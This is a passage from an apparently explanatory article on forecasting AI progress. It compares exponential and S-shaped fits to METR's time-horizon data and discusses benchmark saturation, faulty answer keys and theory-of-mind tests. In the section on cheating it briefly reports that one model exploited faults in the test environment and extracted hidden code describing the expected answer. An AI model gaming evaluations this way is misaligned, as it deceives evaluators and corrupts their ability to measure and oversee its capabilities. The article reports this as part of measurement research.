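The simplest check would be to give the same 40 tasks to a recent model. There is no known rerun on a model from 2025 or 2026, and *Understanding Large Language Models*, a July 2026 review, still cites GPT-4's result.

Such a rerun could distinguish between the forecasts above. For a model released in August 2025, as GPT-5 was, the line through all four scores predicts about 99.5%, or practically all 40 tasks. The line without GPT-4 predicts 91%, or about 36 tasks, and the curve with a ceiling of 80% predicts 32. The first and third forecasts are far enough apart that a score matching either one would be strong evidence against the other.

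The delay has made a high score harder to interpret. Kosinski put the tasks and the models' responses online in 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. A low score would still be informative, because contamination should raise scores. To interpret a perfect score, researchers would need to write new stories to the same design and test both the old and new models on them. They can test the August 2025 version of GPT-5 until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut it down.

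## Did exponential or S-shaped forecasts do better on a longer series?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a longer series for software tasks. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The series runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in 2026, and forecasters have fitted both exponential and S-shaped curves to it. An S-curve from early 2026 implied a ceiling of about five hours at most, but within two weeks METR published an estimate of more than twice that for a new model. The exponential trend that METR first published, with a doubling every seven months, has also proved too slow.

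### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average computed on logarithms, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average). Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours, and each has a definite result that a program can check.

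Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would complete 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about six minutes.

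This S-shaped curve relates one model's success to the length of the task, and has no bearing on whether progress over time is S-shaped. To study progress, METR plots ln h for the record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line in ln h means exponential growth in h, and its slope gives the doubling time. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no maximum, so the scale doesn't force the trend to flatten. The method doesn't work for false-belief stories, because they all take people a minute or two.

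A horizon measures task difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for two hours. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) also warns that many people overstate how precise the estimates are.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are unrealistic and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, one of which is that none involves interacting with other agents. The series is therefore useful here for testing forecasting methods, but not as evidence about theory of mind. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such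 as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

### How the doubling time depends on the data

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using a larger and partly revised set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks, and its last column converts the revised figures into growth over a year.

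| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks | Growth in a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The starting year affects the forecast more than the choice of tasks does. Someone who used only models since 2024 would forecast almost five times as much growth over the next year as someone who used the whole series. The shorter periods contain fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the figures since 2024.

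Revising the tasks changed the trend because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different quantities.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring task length in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the revised tasks,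 GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) one of 60 minutes, so the best models crossed most of this easier range during the period used to calculate the 89-day doubling time. The easier range does not explain growth beyond 30 minutes.

Forecasts for several years ahead depend heavily on these choices. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the seven-month doubling trend and conclude that models will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. With a doubling every 131 days, horizons would reach the same multiple around August 2027. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but they don't test whether a different curve would fit the data as well. The 5,000 is also a ratio of task lengths, and a model that can do tasks twice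 as long isn't obviously twice as capable.

### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the horizons, on the original tasks, of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The inflection point was 6 June 2025. On this fit, growth had been slowing for more than five months when the series ended.

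METR had considered a logistic trend and rejected it because its researchers saw no sign of a slowdown and knew that the early part of an S-curve is almost no help in estimating its ceiling. Ge and colleagues reply that the slowdown is now visible and that their curve fits much better. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Horizons are measured in minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

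This comparison is biased towards the S-curve because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. An extra parameter nearly always improves the fit to existing data, whatever the shape of progress. Ge and colleagues did not set aside any models to test either curve on.

The scale used to measure errors matters more. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, and then compared both curves in minutes. On that scale, the older models hardly affect the result. GPT-4's horizon on the original tasks was 5.4 minutes, and a curve that put it at three times that length would add about 117 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes only 20% too high would add about 1,200.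 The S-curve's low error therefore shows mainly that it passes close to the last few models.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case and so could have achieved an error of 340 or less. Its error was 2,875, presumably because they had fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks rather than to the horizons themselves. Here too, the large difference in error is better evidence about the fitting procedure than about which curve is right.

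Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that nobody can rule out either curve from the data alone. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They do show that a high R² on a logarithmic plot, such as the 0.98 that METR reported, doesn't exclude a recent slowdown. But their estimated inflection point lies close to the end of the data, as it did in Sandberg and colleagues' premature fits to an epidemic.

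### Later models and the ceiling

The S-curve implies a ceiling, so it can be tested against later models. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling, so the ceiling is less than twice the curve's value for GPT-5. METR's estimate for GPT-5 on the original tasks was 138 minutes. The curve's mean squared error is 27 over 15 models, so its squared errors add up to about 411, and it can't miss any one model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. Its value for GPT-5 is therefore at most 158 minutes, and its ceiling is below 316 minutes, or about five and a quarter hours.

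One later result was already available when Ge and colleagues posted their paper. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That is below the ceiling but far above the curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released only days before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 173 minutes, and the curve must pass within 20 minutes of that. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so its result was only weak evidence.

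On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now estimates at 11 hours and 59 minutes on the revised tasks. GPT-5's estimate on those tasks is 214 minutes rather than 138, so the ceiling has to be raised too. Doubling the new estimate puts it at about seven hours, and no later model should exceed that by much.

The next table compares this limit with exponential forecasts for February 2026. Each forecast starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes and covers the six months between the two releases.

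| Forecast or estimate for February 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the S-curve | about 7.1 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 9.3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 14.7 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours |
| The same, without publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |

The main estimate is well above the S-curve's ceiling, but it is just as far above the seven-month exponential. The two best forecasts at this date were exponentials fitted only to recent models.

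However, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its software had unintentionally penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction but GPT-5's 214 minutes doesn't, so correcting GPT-5's figure would widen the gap between them.

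The publicly available tasks are a bigger concern. Excluding them lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost exactly to the S-curve's limit. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. Still, a few tasks shouldn't change the estimate by five hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's full interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is compatible with the S-curve.

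The next record, which METR added in May 2026, was harder to reconcile with it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than twice the limit. Starting again from GPT-5, a horizon that doubles every 131 days reaches 16 hours in mid-May 2026, while one that doubles every seven months reaches it in early October.

The change in growth rates also counts against the S-curve. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate keeps falling and has halved by the inflection point, so doubling times should have been getting longer well before June 2025. By METR's estimates, they got shorter. Fithian's flat stretch may explain some of this, but it can't explain growth from one hour to twelve. The estimates for the newest models depend on the same few long tasks, so they aren't independent, but together they make a ceiling near seven hours very unlikely.

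### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues' paper also contains a second model, which doesn't have this low ceiling. In this model, the horizon is a product of two S-curves. One is for the base model, meaning everything that comes from its size, its data and ordinary training. The other is for reasoning, meaning the training by which models learn to write out intermediate steps:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

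Here d is the release date, b(d) is the S-curve for base models and r(d) is the S-curve for reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each curve contributes. The fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose that several inventions each eventually make the horizon ten times as long, each following its own S-curve, and that their inflection points are four time units apart. The table shows the combined effect of three such inventions, with inflection points at times 2, 6 and 10, and the combined effect when a fourth is added at time 14.

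| Time | Three inventions | Four inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 8 | 185 | 189 |
| 12 | 891 | 1,846 |
| 16 | 998 | 8,907 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9,977 |

Until time 8, both columns grow about nine- or tenfold every four time units, and nobody could distinguish them using realistic measurements. By time 16, the series with three inventions has stopped growing and the other is nearly nine times as high. They diverge because only one gets a fourth invention, and the earlier data contain almost no information about whether a fourth will arrive.

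Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

The function σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and α is the gap between inflection points. Long before its inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ, so the product of k factors grows like e^(kx). Soon after a factor passes its inflection point, it adds almost nothing to growth, and the growth rate drops by 1. With three curves spaced well apart, the doubling time goes from 0.23 to 0.35 to 0.69 time units, and then growth stops. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for each stage. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

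In this simplified version, growth slows at every step, unlike in METR's series. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because the "1 +" in its equation keeps the reasoning factor close to 1 until reasoning training starts to have an effect, and only then does the factor add to the growth. The theorem shows why a product of S-curves must level off if no new ones are added, but it doesn't by itself reproduce the pattern since 2019.

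The date for reasoning is the weakest part of the forecasting model. The inflection point, June 2026, is more than six months after the last language model in the data, and at most seven of the 15 language models have reasoning training. Early data can't determine the ceiling for reasoning any better than for false-belief scores, so the date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Multiplying the two factors is also an assumption, and Ge and colleagues say it still needs substantial work to validate.

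Until about 3 July 2026, the stacked model and METR's seven-month trend make nearly the same predictions. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the seven-month trend gives a horizon of about six and a half hours on that date. METR's estimates were probably above that level by February, even allowing for the revised tasks, so both forecasts were too low. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos results came too early to test the stacked model's more important prediction, that growth will level off after mid-2026 without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning training.

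### Where METR's tasks run out

By July 2026, METR's tasks were too short to test the forecasts. METR (2026) had already called the revised set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. Since May, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

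To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its fitted success curve falls to 50% lies near or beyond the edge of the data. The position of that point then depends on the curve's slope, which depends partly on results from very easy tasks. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

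The choice of curve also matters, since reasonable alternatives to the logistic lower recent horizon estimates by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the highest estimates too, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the times for the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by another 25–40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

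Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. An error that lengthens every task by the same factor changes all the horizons but not the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for instance because METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

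Cheating made the measurements still less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

- If they count as failures, as METR's rules require, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
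- If METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, which could suggest that growth had stopped, while the highest would mean that growth had sped up enormously. These tasks couldn't have shown whether the trend bent in the summer of 2026.

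### Evidence from late 2026

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

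So on tasks that a program can check, the new results favour continued exponential growth over a plateau. They can't yet rule out the stacked model, because its predictions had diverged from METR's trend for only a few months.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an earlier METR report, from 5 November, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Growth had clearly not been slowing since mid-2025, contrary to what the single S-curve implied, although an average over a whole year could hide a slowdown in its last few months.

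OpenAI's figures for its own research work allow a rough check outside METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which means that the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, but the level is much lower, since the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

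Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads data from inside OpenAI less favourably. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both findings can be true, because agents can start to complete many more long tasks some of the time without completing them reliably.

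## Does a flat score mean that the ability has stopped growing?

METR's tasks no longer measured ability clearly once models could do most of them, and percentage scores likewise reveal little near the maximum. A score can also stall well below the maximum because the answer key contains errors. Researchers have to rule out both causes before they can treat a flat score as evidence that the ability has stopped growing.

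### Ability minus difficulty

The earlier example of an easy and a hard test borrowed from item response theory, which specialists in mental testing use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar model to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty. The table uses α = 1.

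| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 23 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 15 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points |
| 3 | 95% | 3 points |
| 4 | 98% | 1 point |

A one-unit gain in ability raises a score from 27% to 50% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. A test needs about 30 questions for the first rise to be statistically significant, and about 280 for the second. At the bottom of the scale, too, a model can improve a great deal and still score close to zero.

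### How to join tests into one scale

Scores start low again on each harder test, so researchers need models that have been tested on both the old test and the new one to join the scores into one long series. In this invented example, the first test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by convention.

| Model | First test | Second test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | not taken | −2 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 0 |
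| C | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| D | not taken | 88% | 5 |

The first test puts B at 0 and C at 3. On the second test, B scores 5% and C scores 50%, so that test must have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. Those values put D at 5. A and D are seven units apart, although they never took the same test.

Real scores are noisy, so Ho and colleagues looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores overall. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to connect the benchmarks.

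The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The method also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same. If newer models have seen the questions in training, the test has become easier for them, and the method counts the resulting gain in score as greater ability. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

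### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with the numbers rescaled. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose as follows:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
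| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch estimates that the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A newer estimate, from September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, but a plateau would appear as a falling rate, and there is no sign of one.

The evidence that growth sped up in 2024 is weaker than the evidence that it continued. On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data without an acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time.

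The scale agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. A straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon had an R² of 0.85, higher than the 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

The index combines many tests, so it could keep rising even if one ability stopped growing. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Steady growth in the index is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind.

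### How long hard tests last

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated about 14 months after its launch.

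The number of problems changed because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, but the correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the rest.

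Many benchmarks become less useful within two years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Of those released in the previous two years, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts were less saturated. The four benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than the public ones, but four is too few for a firm conclusion.

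Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the best models score too close together to separate. In stagnation, however, the scores are lower, and a new kind of model may start them rising again. Their index doesn't measure this difference, because it compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the margin of error and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A high value can therefore mean either that the models have mastered the task or that they are all failing at it equally.

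The figure of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the margin of error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 85%. Their formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions and gives a saturation index of 0.79, which counts as high. With all 400 questions, the index is 0.01. When they switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

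Models can stay well below the top score on a test for years and then approach it quickly. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the benchmarks that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI by July 2026.

Models can also have nearly the same score on one test but very different scores on another. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, a single-author preprint based mostly on developers' own figures, Amin (2026) found that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

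### Faulty answer keys

If some answers in the key are wrong, scores level off below 100%, which can look like a plateau in ability. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of the questions and models always lose those marks. An increase in ability that would have raised the score from 95% to 98% now raises it from 86% to 88%. Someone who measures ability in log-odds and assumes the ceiling is still 100% would estimate only about a quarter of the actual growth.

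SWE-bench Verified may have had such a ceiling. It consists of 500 faults in real software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct repair every time could have scored only about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in Amin's figures, which would have been close to that limit.

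The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official repair can pass checks that would reject other correct repairs, so contamination can push scores above the apparent ceiling. When a benchmark has both faulty checks and contamination, a flat or rising score is weak evidence about coding ability.

Theory-of-mind benchmarks have similar faults. *Think Twice* (2023) used a corrected version of ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated stories like the one about Sally and Ann, because the original answer key was wrong for some second-order questions. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) found that correcting the labels on other language tests markedly raised models' scores and made them more consistent.

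BigToM is a larger case. For *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 scenarios and made 25 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. In one scenario, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The easier questions give what Noor saw and ask what she believes, while the harder ones give what she did next and ask what she must have believed. On the harder questions, people gave the expected answer only 82% of the time when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attributed this to real uncertainty about what the character knew. They estimated that about 3% of the stories contained commonsense errors.

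Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, had 510 people check 600 BigToM scenarios and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. This rule removes ambiguous stories as well as those with wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 98% on the remaining questions, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, report 82.4% for the same model on BigToM, though their prompts and selection of questions may have differed. The cleaned test has probably also lost many of the hardest questions, because people disagree about those most often.

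### The ceilings of ToMBench and OmniToM

ToMBench probably has a ceiling below 100% too. When Chen and colleagues published it in 2024, the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and graduate students averaged 85.4%. On stories about persuading someone, the students gave the official answer only 70% of the time, although the researchers who wrote the questions had agreed on the answers to 95% of them. A model that scores 70% on these stories may therefore understand them as well as the students do.

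*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions from seven of ToMBench's eight tasks. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 80.7%. This average is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it leaves out a task and gives every story equal weight. If we compare them anyway, the size of the gain depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. Log-odds rose by 0.3 if the ceiling is 100%, but by 0.9 if scores are rescaled to a ceiling of 85%, which is close to the students' average.

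OmniToM tests more than whether a model can answer a question correctly. The model first lists what each character in a story believes, then labels beliefs on a prepared list, for instance as true or false and as private or shared. The benchmark contains 22,343 statements from 895 ToMBench stories. The best overall accuracy in the labelling stage was 86%.

For the lists, Bawatneh and colleagues use an F1 score, which is high only if a model lists most of the beliefs in the key and few others. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest score, 61.6%, which may be closer to saturation than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the key, and on 21 trial stories its lists scored only 72.9% against human ones, so a model that listed beliefs exactly as the human annotators did might not score much above 73%.

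Scores also depend on which model judges whether two statements mean the same thing. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points, compared with a gap of 24 points between the best and worst models when GPT-5 was the judge. The order of the models hardly changed. OmniToM is therefore better suited to ranking models tested with the same key and judge than to measuring progress across separate studies.

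### Could theory-of-mind tests share a scale?

No known joint scale exists for theory of mind, and the published studies have too few models in common to build a good one. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on four benchmarks. Bawatneh and colleagues tested ten models on OmniToM and most of them on ToMBench questions as well. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. The invented example above required two models to determine the second test's difficulty and slope, and noisy scores would require many more.

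Differences between versions of the tests make scores harder to compare. Kim and colleagues used a paraphrased ToMi and their own cleaned BigToM, so their scores shouldn't be compared directly with scores on the originals. Scores for newer models are also missing. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) relied on existing scores for the same four benchmarks, although this meant analysing older models than planned.

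To fill the gaps, researchers would mainly need to run a range of old and new models on the same corrected questions and publish the results for each question. Weak models would matter as much as strong ones, because if every model scores 98% on a test, its scores can't be linked to those on other tests.

Even complete data might not fit on one scale. These are some of the results from Kim and colleagues:

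| Model | Paraphrased ToMi | Cleaned BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 98.0% | 11.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.3% | 96.8% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0% | 97.2% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 47.0% |

FANToM uses conversations that people leave and rejoin, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. In MMToM-QA, a person searches a house for an object, and the model answers questions about what the person believes or wants.

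A single number can't describe a model's theory of mind, because the model that does better on one test can do worse on another. DeepSeek R1 is 36 points ahead of o3-mini on FANToM and 22.5 points behind it on MMToM-QA. Both gaps are more than four times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Rankings also conflict within OmniToM, where Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last of nine at answering questions about the same stories.

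A single average can also hide opposite changes. On the paraphrased ToMi, GPT-4o got 38.5% of false-belief questions and 80.5% of true-belief questions right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. Its average was higher, at 68% compared with 59.5%, even though it did much worse on half of the test. A benchmark would need at least two scores, one for how well a model tracks beliefs and another for how readily it assumes that characters are mistaken.

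A joint scale can be useful despite these mismatches. The Epoch Capabilities Index has similar ones, but each has little effect because the index averages over dozens of benchmarks. With four or five theory-of-mind tests, a single odd result would have far more influence, so separate scales for different kinds of question would be safer.

### What harder tests add

When researchers make a test harder, the extra difficulty may have little to do with theory of mind. Gandhi and colleagues criticise ToMi because its stories also test memory and object tracking. In ToMBench, one of the tasks on which models did worst involves arithmetic. The model is told that a football team has 18 players, almost a third of them goalkeepers, and must say how many goalkeepers there are. Tests that require a model to act on its answer also require planning. Scores on such tests could therefore rise because memory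 or general reasoning improved, or stall while theory of mind was still improving.

Researchers can check for this by asking factual questions about the same stories. Suppose that a longer story lowers scores on belief questions from 90% to 60%. If scores on factual questions fall just as much, the extra length probably made the story harder to remember. If they don't fall, the extra length made it harder to work out what the characters believe.

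Some evidence suggests that current tests measure more than memory. Bawatneh and colleagues found that models were better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what each character believed. But models labelled 72% of first-order beliefs correctly and 75% of second-order and third-order ones, so the difficulty did not grow steadily with the order of belief. Adding orders may therefore be a poor way to make a test harder.

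General reasoning doesn't explain all the differences either. o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored lower on FANToM than GPT-4o, which is not one. Kim and colleagues also found that longer written reasoning was not associated with better answers. But o3-mini might have scored lower for other reasons, such as the strict scoring or the answer format. Matched factual questions, scored just as strictly, would help separate these explanations.

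## Do high scores survive small changes to the tasks?

Harder tests often demand more memory or arithmetic as well as more theory of mind. Researchers can avoid most of the extra memory and arithmetic by changing one detail in a story a model already solves, such as making an opaque bag transparent. In early 2023, changes like this made GPT-3.5 fail false-belief stories it had passed in their original form. Newer models solve most of the changed stories but still fail two kinds almost every time, though it isn't clear that people would do much better on those.

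### Ullman's variations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two stories from the first version of Kosinski's study and changed each in four ways. He gave the altered stories to GPT-3.5, the model with the best results in that version, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to different continuations.

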